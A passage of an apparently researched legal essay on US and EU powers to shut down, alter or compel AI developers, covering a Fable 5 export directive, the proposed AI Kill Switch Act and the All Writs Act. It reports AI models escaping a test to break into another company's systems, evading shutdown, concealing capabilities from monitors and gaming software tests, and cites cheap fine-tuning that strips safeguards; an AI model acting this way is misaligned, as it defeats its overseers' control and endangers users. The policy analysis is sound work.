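One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, sued instead. Legion makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so there was little left for the court to set aside.

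### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was one of the four members who questioned Lutnick. On July 23, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that defines a process for shutting down a model.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. The bill applies to a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It can also apply to a business that builds a covered model into its own product. It exempts anyone who offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

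If the $500 million in revenue has to come from the particular model, a new model would escape the bill in the year of its release, when its developer knows least about how it behaves. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025. Congress more likely means the company's revenue from all such systems, but the wording allows both readings. Homeland Security could settle the question, because the bill requires it, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

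Each covered company would have to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from processing requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the model down.

When it writes the detailed rules, Homeland Security would also have to consider milder steps a company might take, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The department would have to consider the risk that such a step would disrupt critical infrastructure.

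The developer of a hosted model can already do most of this, as Anthropic showed on June 12. The requirement would matter more for a company whose model runs partly on other people's systems. For open-weight models, the bill requires Homeland Security only to consider how companies release their weights when it revises the definitions. The bill does not address copies people have already downloaded.

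### When Homeland Security could order a shutdown

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A covered incident is any of these:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
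- the model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The company would have to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which could mean suspending one account, throttling the model or shutting it down completely. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Homeland Security would then check that it had complied, inspecting the premises if necessary.

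The last kind of incident is much broader than the others. Nobody has to be hurt, and the bill sets no minimum for how serious the unintended goal must be. Developers often find that a model has pursued something slightly different from what they wanted, for example by making a software test pass without fixing the fault. Read literally, the bill could allow an emergency order in a case like that. The proportionality requirement would limit what Homeland Security could demand, but not when it could intervene.

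In other respects the power is narrow. It applies only after an incident has occurred, so a credible warning would not be enough. The incident must also have happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* notes that the testing exclusion would seem to leave out an identical event. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that a model which has escaped is no longer in one.

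The bill probably would not have authorized the June directive against Anthropic either. Amazon's researchers found the flaw by testing Fable 5, the model was following their instructions, and nobody reported any harm.

### Penalties and court review

A company that failed to maintain the required capability, or to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. The maximum for disobeying an emergency order would be $20 million a day. Before imposing either penalty, Homeland Security would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and consider how serious the violation was and whether the company had tried in good faith to comply. Companies would have 30 days to correct minor violations without penalty.

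A company could ask the department to reconsider an emergency order within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill does not set a deadline for the court's decision or a standard for judging the order, and it does not expressly allow the court to suspend the order while the case is pending. Most of the commercial damage could occur before the court ruled.

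Even so, this is more review than export-control law offers. A developer could go directly to an appeals court, and the government would have to show that one of the listed incidents had occurred. Homeland Security could also ask the Attorney General to sue a developer that was violating the law or about to violate it. A federal judge might then issue an injunction against the developer, which would be a party to the case.

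### The bill's status

At the end of November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when unpassed bills expire. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, which should help him reintroduce the bill if it fails.

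Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from going further than the federal government. For now, his own proposal gives nobody any power, though either side in a dispute over the All Writs Act might cite it.

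### The European Union's power

European Union law already allows regulators to take a model off the market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported in August 2026, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, that these powers took effect on August 2.

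The Commission can act when a restriction is "necessary and appropriate", even if no one has died and the model has not escaped its developer's control. It can also demand access to the model to test it first. Its power is wider in this respect than the one in Lieu's bill, but the process is slower. The Commission may begin with a formal dialogue in which the provider offers to fix the problem, and it normally has to let the provider comment before it acts, except in urgent cases. EU courts can review the outcome.

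A European restriction would also apply only within the EU, though its effects could extend further. A developer would have to separate European customers from everyone else, which is easier than checking each user's nationality. Anthropic might have kept most of its American customers in June if Lutnick had blocked access from abroad instead of access by foreigners.

### Should governments be able to switch off a model?

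Supporters of Lieu's bill, including Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argue that no law now ensures that anyone can stop a dangerous system (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A developer can usually switch off its own hosted model, but it loses money when it does and may disagree with officials about the danger, as Anthropic did. TJ Marlin, the head of an AI security company, told Computer Weekly that the public should not have to take a company's word that it can shut its system down (*US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*).

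Even Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. On the night it withdrew the models, the company asked for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The events of June are a good argument for such a process, because officials who thought they faced an emergency used a law meant for other purposes. As a result, the British government's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them.

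Marlin also gave several reasons for caution. American orders cannot reach foreign models or copies of open-weight models, so criminals could keep using them. Officials cannot stop an incident they have not detected, and a false alarm might shut down something that hospitals or power companies depend on. The switch would also attract attackers, who could try to steal it or fake an order. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further, arguing that kill switches would bring about the disaster their supporters fear. That seems exaggerated for hosted models, since their developers can already turn them off and already have to protect those controls. The danger would grow if the government required every company to use the same mechanism.

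A more serious worry is that officials might use the power to reward or punish companies. A person familiar with the June directive called it a "de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that companies would not dare to cross the White House. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, makes a similar point about President Trump's June 2 executive order, which set up voluntary reviews of new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The firm argues that the reviews are voluntary in name only once companies have seen a directive backed by criminal penalties. Defense Secretary Hegseth, who had blacklisted Anthropic months earlier, publicly celebrated the export controls. That does not prove that Commerce was retaliating, and Amazon's warning gave officials a separate reason to act. But the public could not judge which reason mattered more, because Commerce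 did not publish its evidence.

Lieu's bill would reduce this risk by listing the incidents that justify an order, although its broad definition of loss of control weakens the protection. It would not repeal the export-control powers, so Commerce could still send a letter like Lutnick's even if Homeland Security had no grounds to act. The Atlantic Council proposes stricter conditions for any emergency order that suspends public access to a model. Officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. The expiry date would be the most useful addition to the bill, because without one a company might have to keep making concessions until Homeland Security agreed to end the order.

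## Could the Act make a developer help with one user?

The June 2026 directive took Fable 5 away from every customer because officials feared what a few of them might do. A court dealing with one suspect would usually need a much narrower order. It might order the developer to hand over the suspect's chat records, report his activity as it happens, suspend his account, or even make the model question him. Statutes cover records and live monitoring, so the All Writs Act has only a small role there. The Act could have a larger role in suspending a chatbot account or questioning someone through a chatbot, because Congress has passed no statutes on either, but those orders are also harder to justify.

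### How close is the developer to its user?

The developer of a hosted model would find it harder than Apple did to argue that it is too remote from a suspect. Jun Feng owned his iPhone, and Apple had no part in what he did with it. Someone who uses a hosted chatbot sends every message to servers the developer controls. In 1977 Justice White relied on the gamblers' continuing use of New York Telephone's lines, and a suspect who keeps using a chatbot depends on its developer in much the same way. The developer may even be closer to the suspect than New York Telephone was to the gamblers, because its model writes every reply, while the telephone company only carried its customers' conversations.

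A developer can still argue that it is too far removed from the crime. It isn't a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, and its service may have nothing to do with the crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a child exploitation case in which investigators wanted to trace a suspect through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. He had asked it what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. OpenAI's servers held evidence of who he was, but the exchange wasn't part of his alleged crimes, whereas the gamblers in the 1977 case were using the telephone lines to run their business. A judge would probably find OpenAI's connection close enough to order it to hand over records, though it is weaker than the telephone company's was.

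The connection also weakens when a user reaches the model through another company's app, as many people do, because the developer may know only that company. An investigator should usually start there. The developer of an open-weight model has no connection to a suspect who runs a copy on his own computer.

### Chat records

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect messages and files that companies hold for their customers. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2703, the government can use a subpoena, a court order or a warrant, depending on what it wants, to make a provider disclose them. The statute covers services that let people send electronic communications and services that store or process data for the public.

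Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that chatbots fit these definitions. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the exchange between a person's browser and a website as an electronic communication, even though a computer is at the other end. They have also counted search queries as the content of such communications, and a prompt is much like a search query. Lawyers on a panel summarized in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* mostly agreed, but acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because the statute's definitions are outdated.

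Federal investigators seem to have assumed that the statute applies. In September 2025 they obtained a warrant that *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes as the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI's user data. *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (Winston & Strawn, 2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*, in Maine. Agents were looking for the administrator of several hidden websites that hosted child abuse material, and they knew only his username. He had told an undercover agent about his ChatGPT conversations, including one about Sherlock Holmes. The warrant therefore identified the account by its prompts and replies, and ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's name, login details and internet addresses. OpenAI apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet.

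The agent's sworn statement cited § 2703, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to xAI's chatbot, Grok. Such requests are still rare at OpenAI, given that its service has hundreds of millions of users. The company received 71 government requests of all kinds in the second half of 2024. A year later it received 75 for content alone, according to its *Government Requests for User Data*.

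If the Stored Communications Act applies, prosecutors don't need the All Writs Act to get existing records. If it doesn't, they could get an ordinary search warrant and, if the company refused to retrieve the data, ask for an order under the All Writs Act, as the FBI did with the leased telephone lines. The factors would favor them because the developer holds the records on its own servers, copying them is easy, and there may be no other copy.

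The police may not always need a warrant for chats. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) explains that some readings of that statute let the government obtain content more than 180 days old without one. But the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, may still require one. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that it does for email.

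The Supreme Court strengthened that argument on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a credit union robbery had used a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were near a place at a given time. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the justices held 6–3 that getting a person's phone location data this way is a search, even though a technology company holds the data. They left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) reports. Chats aren't location data, however, and *Warshak* is the better authority for protecting them, according to an analysis published by Best Lawyers. An All Writs Act order could not replace a missing warrant, because the Act gives police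 no power to search.

The All Writs Act would not help private litigants much either. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that the Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers to disclose the contents of private communications. Someone suing a ChatGPT user can ask that user for the chats, but a judge who used the All Writs Act to get them from OpenAI would be overriding a statute that already governs their disclosure.

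A gap arises when the developer has not kept the data, or has not organized it so that anyone can find the right account. Google once changed how it stored location histories so that it could no longer comply with geofence warrants. Pfefferkorn quotes Jackie O'Neil, then a Harvard law student, who wrote that without a way to make companies "retain or organize their data", police are at the companies' mercy. Prosecutors might ask a court to use the Act to make a developer do either.

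The older cases suggest limits on what a judge should order. Mountain Bell had to run a tracing program it already used, so a developer that can already search its chats for a phrase would probably have to run the search. Ordering a developer to build a new search system, or to keep conversations it normally deletes, would be closer to what the FBI wanted in San Bernardino. A search for a common phrase would also return chats from many people who aren't suspects. The Maine warrant avoided this by describing two distinctive conversations, and OpenAI requires requests to identify the account "unambiguously".

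### Reports as they happen

Federal courts have already used the Act to make a company report on one person for months. In March 2020 the *Forbes* journalist Thomas Brewster found a Justice Department application that a Southern California court had apparently unsealed by mistake. It sought an order against Sabre, a travel-booking company that processes about a third of all air travel reservations. As Bress (2023) describes it in *Forbes Media LLC v. United States*, the order would require Sabre to check its records for signs that a fugitive was traveling and report his account activity to the FBI every week for six months. The application cited earlier orders against Sabre from federal courts in California, Washington, Pennsylvania and Virginia. The government calls these "hot watch" orders, according to the Northern District of California's *In Re Forbes Media LLC and Thomas Brewster* (2021).

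Each order supported a warrant for someone's arrest, so the Act's requirement of an underlying order was easy to meet. Sabre only had to look at records it already kept. A developer that received a similar order could hardly argue that requiring continuing reports is unprecedented.

The orders are weaker authority on whether such reports are lawful. Brewster and *Forbes* asked the courts to unseal the Sabre files, and the Ninth Circuit decided only that the public had no right to see them yet. Judge Daniel Bress wrote that courts may order companies to help carry out arrest warrants, citing the Plum Creek decision's phrase about "nonburdensome technical assistance". But nobody in the appeal asked the court to cancel an order, and he did not apply the New York Telephone factors.

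Bress considered whether courts had traditionally opened such proceedings to the public and whether openness would help the proceedings work. He found no tradition of access, since judges had handled these applications ex parte and under seal, and he thought publicity would reveal to fugitives how the FBI was looking for them. *Forbes* replied that people can often challenge a search warrant later, whereas the target of a Sabre order may never hear of it. Bress answered that suspects and companies could still object, and he did not decide whether the records should become public after an arrest.

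That answer is not very reassuring, because a suspect can't object to an order he doesn't know about, and a company that can comply easily has little reason to object for him. In December 2022, a federal court in western Pennsylvania had ruled the other way on another Sabre order. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, whose lawyers represented *Forbes*, reports that the judge found a strong presumption of public access and would allow only limited redactions to protect the target's identity. That approach seems better because the public could see what companies have to do, and the fugitive would not be warned.

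The civil liberties group Restore the Fourth (2022) suggested in a brief supporting *Forbes* that agencies may be using the All Writs Act because the surveillance statutes are so demanding. The Act contains none of the conditions for a wiretap order. To get that order, the government must show probable cause that the surveillance will reveal evidence of a listed felony. It must also show that ordinary methods have failed or probably would, and limit how many unrelated conversations it intercepts.

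The wiretap statute should prevent courts from using the All Writs Act to make a developer help monitor a suspect's conversations with a chatbot. Agents who want to read the prompts and replies as they appear are asking to intercept electronic communications. The wiretap statute already has rules for that, including the provider's duty to assist, so there is no gap for the Act to fill. The pen register statute probably covers live reports of when the suspect connects and from which internet address. That leaves the Act with events on the account that are not communications, such as a change of payment card, which are the closest match to Sabre's flight bookings.

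The government might try to avoid the wiretap statute by asking for a weekly copy of the suspect's saved chats and calling them stored records. A judge should be suspicious, because a chatbot saves a conversation almost as soon as it happens. If weekly copies needed no wiretap order, daily or hourly copies wouldn't either, and the statute would restrict very little. The government could instead apply for a new warrant each time it wanted more chats, and a judge would check whether it still had grounds.

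*Chatrie* may also affect these orders. An arrest warrant lets the police seize a person but doesn't by itself authorize them to search records of where his phone has been. If a developer's reports would reveal where the phone has been, the government may now need a search warrant as well. The Supreme Court did not consider flight bookings, so the effect on Sabre is less clear.

A chatbot provider probably does not have to build in a way to monitor users live, because CALEA exempts information services. A hosted chatbot fits that category well because people use it to produce and retrieve information, though the exemption might not cover a product that also connects ordinary telephone calls. A court should not use the All Writs Act to make an exempt developer build in surveillance. The developer would still have to obey a valid wiretap order that it can carry out with its existing tools.

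The New York Telephone factors therefore matter mainly for the few reports that no surveillance statute covers. The developer is close to the user as long as the user keeps logging in. An automatic alert or a weekly check would impose little burden, but the burden would grow if employees had to watch the account around the clock. The government would find necessity harder to prove, because past records may already identify the suspect or show where he lives. A fugitive has to travel, which explains the government's interest in Sabre, but he can hide for months without using a chatbot.

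### Suspending the account

A California judge has ordered OpenAI to keep one user locked out of ChatGPT, but he did not rely on the Act. Judge Harold Kahn of San Francisco Superior Court issued the temporary restraining order on April 13, 2026, at the request of a woman suing as Jane Doe. The order would last until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

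Doe alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to produce false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. Police arrested him in January on four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but then ordered his release because of a procedural failure. Doe expected him to go straight back to ChatGPT. In her lawsuit, she also alleged that OpenAI's automated safety system had shut down his account in August 2025 for activity it labeled "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee restored it the next day.

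The ruling is a weak precedent for ordering a third party to act. OpenAI was the defendant, so Kahn could give it orders without the All Writs Act, which applies only to federal courts anyway. OpenAI had also suspended the account five days earlier, so the order only required it to keep the account suspended. Kahn also told OpenAI to give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers, which is more surprising because the Stored Communications Act generally forbids such disclosures.

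A federal court could use the All Writs Act to make a developer outside the case suspend a user's account only if the suspension would support another order. That order could be a release condition forbidding a defendant to use chatbots, or an injunction against a stalker. Making the developer close the person's account would stop him from using it to violate the order. This would resemble Google's botnet case, where the court ordered registries to take away domains that the defendants could no longer lawfully use. A search warrant would not be enough, because closing an account would not help the search and may alert the suspect.

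No statute sets out when a court can make an AI company suspend a user, which leaves a gap for the Act to fill, and the factors mostly favor the order. The developer provides the service the person is misusing, and it already suspends accounts on its own initiative. Necessity depends on whether the ban works without the developer's help. Most people would obey a judge who threatened to jail them, but a court could hardly count on that with a man whom another court had found unfit to stand trial. However, even if the developer suspends his account, someone determined to use AI can open one with a competitor.

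Keeping the person out would be much more work than closing one account. In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), Doe's lawyers also asked that OpenAI make sure the user had not created new accounts. OpenAI could search for his name, email address or payment card, but he might use someone else's. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when it could not tell which of its customers were foreigners. A court could reasonably order a search for accounts linked to the known one, but not a new identity check for every user.

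The strongest objection is the user's freedom of speech. OpenAI told Kahn that the request was too broad under *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 Supreme Court decision that struck down a law keeping registered sex offenders off social media. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) also identifies serious First Amendment problems. OpenAI may close an account whenever it likes, but a court that orders it to do so is restricting what the user can read and write. The post accepts that courts can limit the speech of people they have jailed or committed, but questions whether a judge can do so by emergency order in a separate case where the user had no chance to be heard.

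The All Writs Act requires an underlying order, which would help protect the user if judges enforced that requirement. The court would have to impose the ban on the user, ordinarily after hearing from him or his lawyer, before it called on the developer. The court could also choose a narrower restriction. If a man must not contact his former girlfriend, the developer might be able to block requests that mention her and let him use the rest of the service. This filter would miss nicknames and indirect descriptions, but it would answer much of the *Packingham* objection.

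### Questioning the suspect through the model

A developer could probably make a hosted model question one suspect without retraining it, by adding hidden instructions to his conversations. Investigators might want the model to ask where he put a weapon, or to suggest a meeting place where officers would be waiting. No court is known to have ordered anything like this.

The wiretap statute covers agents who read the conversation live, and the Stored Communications Act covers agents who collect it afterward. Neither provides for changing what the model tells the suspect, and the government could argue that this leaves a gap for the All Writs Act to fill. But the wiretap statute requires providers to assist unobtrusively and with little interference in the customer's service. An order to use the service to interrogate the customer would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, even if Congress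 never thought of forbidding such an order.

Making the model question a suspect would also go beyond carrying out a search warrant, because a search warrant lets the police look for evidence that already exists, and the suspect's answers do not exist yet. The government would do better with an arrest warrant, because having the model lure a fugitive to a meeting place would help the police arrest him. The Sabre orders also supported arrest warrants, but Sabre only had to report what its customers did, not deceive them.

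The developer could not claim to be too remote from the case, since it runs the conversation, and the work might take an engineer an hour. The burden would be having to deceive its own customer. White thought it important that New York Telephone used pen registers itself and did not find them offensive. A developer does not normally trick its users into confessing, and people who learned that it might would have good reason to stop confiding in its model. Orenstein counted that kind of lost trust as a burden on Apple, and the case for counting it is stronger here because the deception would happen inside the product.

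The developer would also have a better free-speech argument than Apple had, because these questions would work only if the suspect read them and believed they came from an ordinary chatbot. Apple's unlocking software would have worked even if nobody read its code. If prosecutors had already charged the suspect, questioning him without his lawyer could also violate his Sixth Amendment right to legal help.

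Necessity would also be hard to show, because police officers can pose as someone else. In the Maine investigation, an undercover agent persuaded the suspect to describe his own ChatGPT conversations before OpenAI had done anything.

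## Could the Act make a developer alter or withdraw a model?

No federal court appears to have used the All Writs Act to make a developer change a model or switch it off. Such an order would affect people who have nothing to do with the case, whereas closing one person's account leaves other users unaffected. The closest reported order came from a California state court and kept an alleged stalker off ChatGPT, but it covered only his accounts and bound OpenAI as a defendant.

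Nobody seems to have published a full argument for using the Act against a model, either. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys the federal powers that might help the government track and license advanced AI, and concludes, in short, that existing law could not support full oversight. The survey deliberately includes long shots such as the Atomic Energy Act, but not the All Writs Act. That omission is weak evidence, since the survey is mainly about what executive agencies could do.

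Other writers give reasons that would count against such orders. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that agencies would need new legislation to restrict the release of models. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, treats forced changes to a model's training as compelled speech.

Some judges may still feel pressure to act. According to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*, the new chief judge of the federal trial court in Northern California asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave courts "to figure out how we're going to do this". A judge looking for an existing power might well turn to the All Writs Act because its wording is general.

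### One defendant, three requests

Suppose prosecutors have charged a man with wire fraud. He used a hosted model that serves millions of people to write letters to elderly investors, posing as their brokers. He also paid the developer for a private version of the model and trained it on account records he had stolen, so it could answer his victims' questions convincingly. He is free until his trial, and the letters are still going out.

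Prosecutors do not accuse the developer of anything. They ask a federal judge to use the Act to make it do three things:

- (a) add a filter that blocks the fraudulent letters
- (b) retrain the model to remove a safeguard that makes it refuse to reveal people's bank details
- (c) withdraw the model until the fraud stops.

Agents might make request (b) because the safeguard stops the private version from answering questions about whose records it learned. A model can memorize parts of its training data, but nobody can find them by reading the weights, so agents may have to question the model.

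The developer runs the model the man is using, so it is probably close enough to the fraud for the Act to apply to it. The prosecutors would have a harder time finding another court order in the case that supports what they want.

### Which underlying order could support each request?

A search warrant lets agents look for evidence that already exists. It could support (b), at least for the private version, because the stolen records are evidence and the safeguard blocks access to them much as the lock on an iPhone does. It could not support (a), because a filter would prevent future letters but would not help agents find evidence. It could not support withdrawing the model either, because that would not help anyone search it.

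Prosecutors could also get a forfeiture restraint, which freezes property that the government may take after a conviction. Under 21 U.S.C. § 853(e), a judge can issue an injunction or "take any other action to preserve the availability of property". In a fraud case, that property is mainly the money the defendant made. The restraint might also cover unused credit in his account with the developer and whatever rights he has in his private version of the model. The Act could then support an order barring the developer from letting him delete that version. But the restraint does not cover the main model, which belongs to the developer. Because a restraint is meant to keep property as it is, it would also be an odd basis for retraining the private version.

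An injunction against the man is the best basis for (a). Under 18 U.S.C. § 1345, the government can sue to stop a continuing fraud, and the judge can "take such other action, as is warranted" to prevent serious injury. Prosecutors might argue that these words already cover the developer. The Justice Department was more cautious in 2020, when it used the statute against small telephone carriers that passed along fraudulent robocalls. It sued the carriers and their owners, alleging that they knowingly took part, and did not seek an order against them as bystanders.

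The injunction would forbid one man from defrauding investors. A filter that blocks his letters would only enforce that ban. If the filter blocked every letter about a frozen brokerage account, it would also stop honest brokers from sending them, though the injunction would not restrict those brokers. Request (c) goes much further because it would take the model away from millions of people to restrain one man.

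### What the Kill Switch bill implies

The developer would probably tell the judge that Congress is already considering who should be able to shut down a model. How much that matters depends on how the judge reads the Act.

In the Brooklyn iPhone case, the government argued that courts keep their power under the All Writs Act unless Congress prohibits the order or covers the subject comprehensively. On that view, the AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in a House committee at the end of November, does not affect that power. Magistrate Judge Orenstein thought a court could not grant a power that Congress had considered and declined to give. A judge who agreed with him would have to decide whether not having passed the bill yet counts as declining.

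A Senate episode slightly strengthens the developer's argument. In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, sought unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul blocked it (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). But a single senator can defeat a request for unanimous consent, so Paul's objection, unlike the unanimous vote in Orenstein's hypothetical, is poor evidence of what Congress as a whole wanted.

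Luo's rule would favor the developer more clearly, because it stops courts from filling a gap that exists only because legislators disagree. Under the Eleventh Circuit's approach, the judge would look instead at the laws Congress has passed. The closest are probably the export-control and defense-production statutes, in which Congress gave powers to the president and his officials for national security and defense. Stopping one fraudster has little to do with either purpose. That is a better argument against (c) than anything a judge could infer from a stalled bill.

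If the Kill Switch bill became law, it would affect the three requests differently. It would set out when the government can order a shutdown, who decides and which court reviews the decision. A judge would probably conclude that, because the statute specifically addresses withdrawal, the All Writs Act could not be used to order it. The man's letters would not justify a shutdown under the bill either, because the model only did what its user asked and nothing suggests that its developer has lost control of it.

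The bill might make (a) easier to get. The text on the U.S. House of Representatives site would require covered companies to be able to suspend a pattern of use that poses a risk of "a violation of law or the terms of service", and might require them to be able to disable a single capability. A developer with those tools would find it hard to argue that using them under a court order was a heavy burden. The bill does not settle what courts can already order.

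Nothing in the bill provides for removing a safeguard. Its examples of loss of control include a model that alters "safety restrictions" without permission, which suggests that its sponsors want to keep safeguards in place. But that example doesn't cover a developer acting on a court order, so it would help only slightly against (b).

### Adding a filter

Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 gives a rough idea of the work an order to alter a model might require. The company trained it in less than three weeks in June 2026, but it blocks harmless requests more often.

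A filter for fraud would probably make more mistakes. A fraudulent letter from a broker can match an honest one word for word, because the fraud depends on who sends it. A filter applied to everyone would either let many of the man's letters through or block many legitimate ones.

A filter on the man's own accounts would avoid most of that problem. A judge would first ask why the developer couldn't just suspend those accounts. There could be a good reason not to, such as his needing the model for a lawful job or to prepare his defense. Prosecutors might also want the developer to search all accounts for the exact text of letters already in evidence, in case he opens a new account. Few innocent customers would produce the same text.

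A judge could probably order either of these narrow filters, so long as an injunction already binds the man, the developer can use its existing tools and the government pays. A general fraud filter would go too far, because most of the people it affected would be strangers to the case.

The developer's best reply is that even a narrow filter makes it police the defendant. A registry can take away a domain in one step, but the developer would have to keep updating its filter because the man in the example can reword his letters every day. Rule 65(d)(2), which limits whom an injunction binds, exists partly to protect outsiders from such duties. This is a good argument against an open-ended order, but a judge can answer most of it by setting an end date and requiring the developer to block only the text that prosecutors supply. The Mountain Bell order had similar limits on time and effort.

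### Removing a safeguard

Removing a model's safeguard may take far less work than the unlocking software Apple expected to spend weeks writing. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. This may work less well on newer models, but a developer that holds the weights does not have to get around its own defenses. It would therefore have trouble arguing that the labor alone was an unreasonable burden.

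The danger is a stronger objection if prosecutors want the change made to the model that everyone uses. Jones Walker, a law firm, says that weakening security for one purpose "weakens it for all purposes". It draws this lesson from the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government plan for telephone encryption that officials could unlock, and sees the same issue in the 2016 order against Apple. A judge should not find it reasonable to retrain the public model for one search if that would let any user ask for other people's bank details.

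Prosecutors would therefore ask the developer to retrain only the private version, on a computer with no outside connection. That would answer the Clipper Chip objection fairly well. The case would then resemble San Bernardino, where the government wanted new software for a single phone. No court has decided whether the Act allows that.

A developer ordered to alter a model might be in a weaker position than Apple, which had never built a tool to defeat its own security. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described testing "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual refusals, to find out how dangerous the underlying abilities are. A developer that regularly makes such models for its own tests could not easily call the work offensive in itself, just as New York Telephone could not easily say that of the pen registers it regularly used. The developer could still object to doing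 the work for the police.

The request would often fail the necessity requirement anyway, because prosecutors would first need to rule out other ways to get the records. The developer may have kept the file of records that the man uploaded for training, and agents could then get it with an ordinary warrant. They might also find the records on his computer. If a separate filter causes the refusals, the developer could turn it off for one session without retraining anything.

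The agents would also have to explain how they could use the answers. Models sometimes produce plausible but false details, and one trained to stop refusing may give a bank account number that belongs to nobody. After *Shoop v. Twyford*, a court should ask how the agents would tell a real record from an invented one. They could check each name with a bank, so the answers might be useful as leads even if no jury saw them.

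An order to retrain the public model would exceed the Act. An order to retrain an isolated private copy would probably fail in most cases, because agents could get the records more easily elsewhere. If agents had no alternative, the outcome would be uncertain, and a judge who agreed with the original San Bernardino order could grant the request.

### Withdrawing the model

The Fable 5 shutdown is the best available evidence of the burden of withdrawing a model. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says it lasted 18 days, counting from the Commerce Department's letter on June 12 to the end of the controls on June 30. The newsletter writer adakonig, in *The Wrong Lever*, counts 19 days to the same date, which is correct if the count includes both the first and last days.

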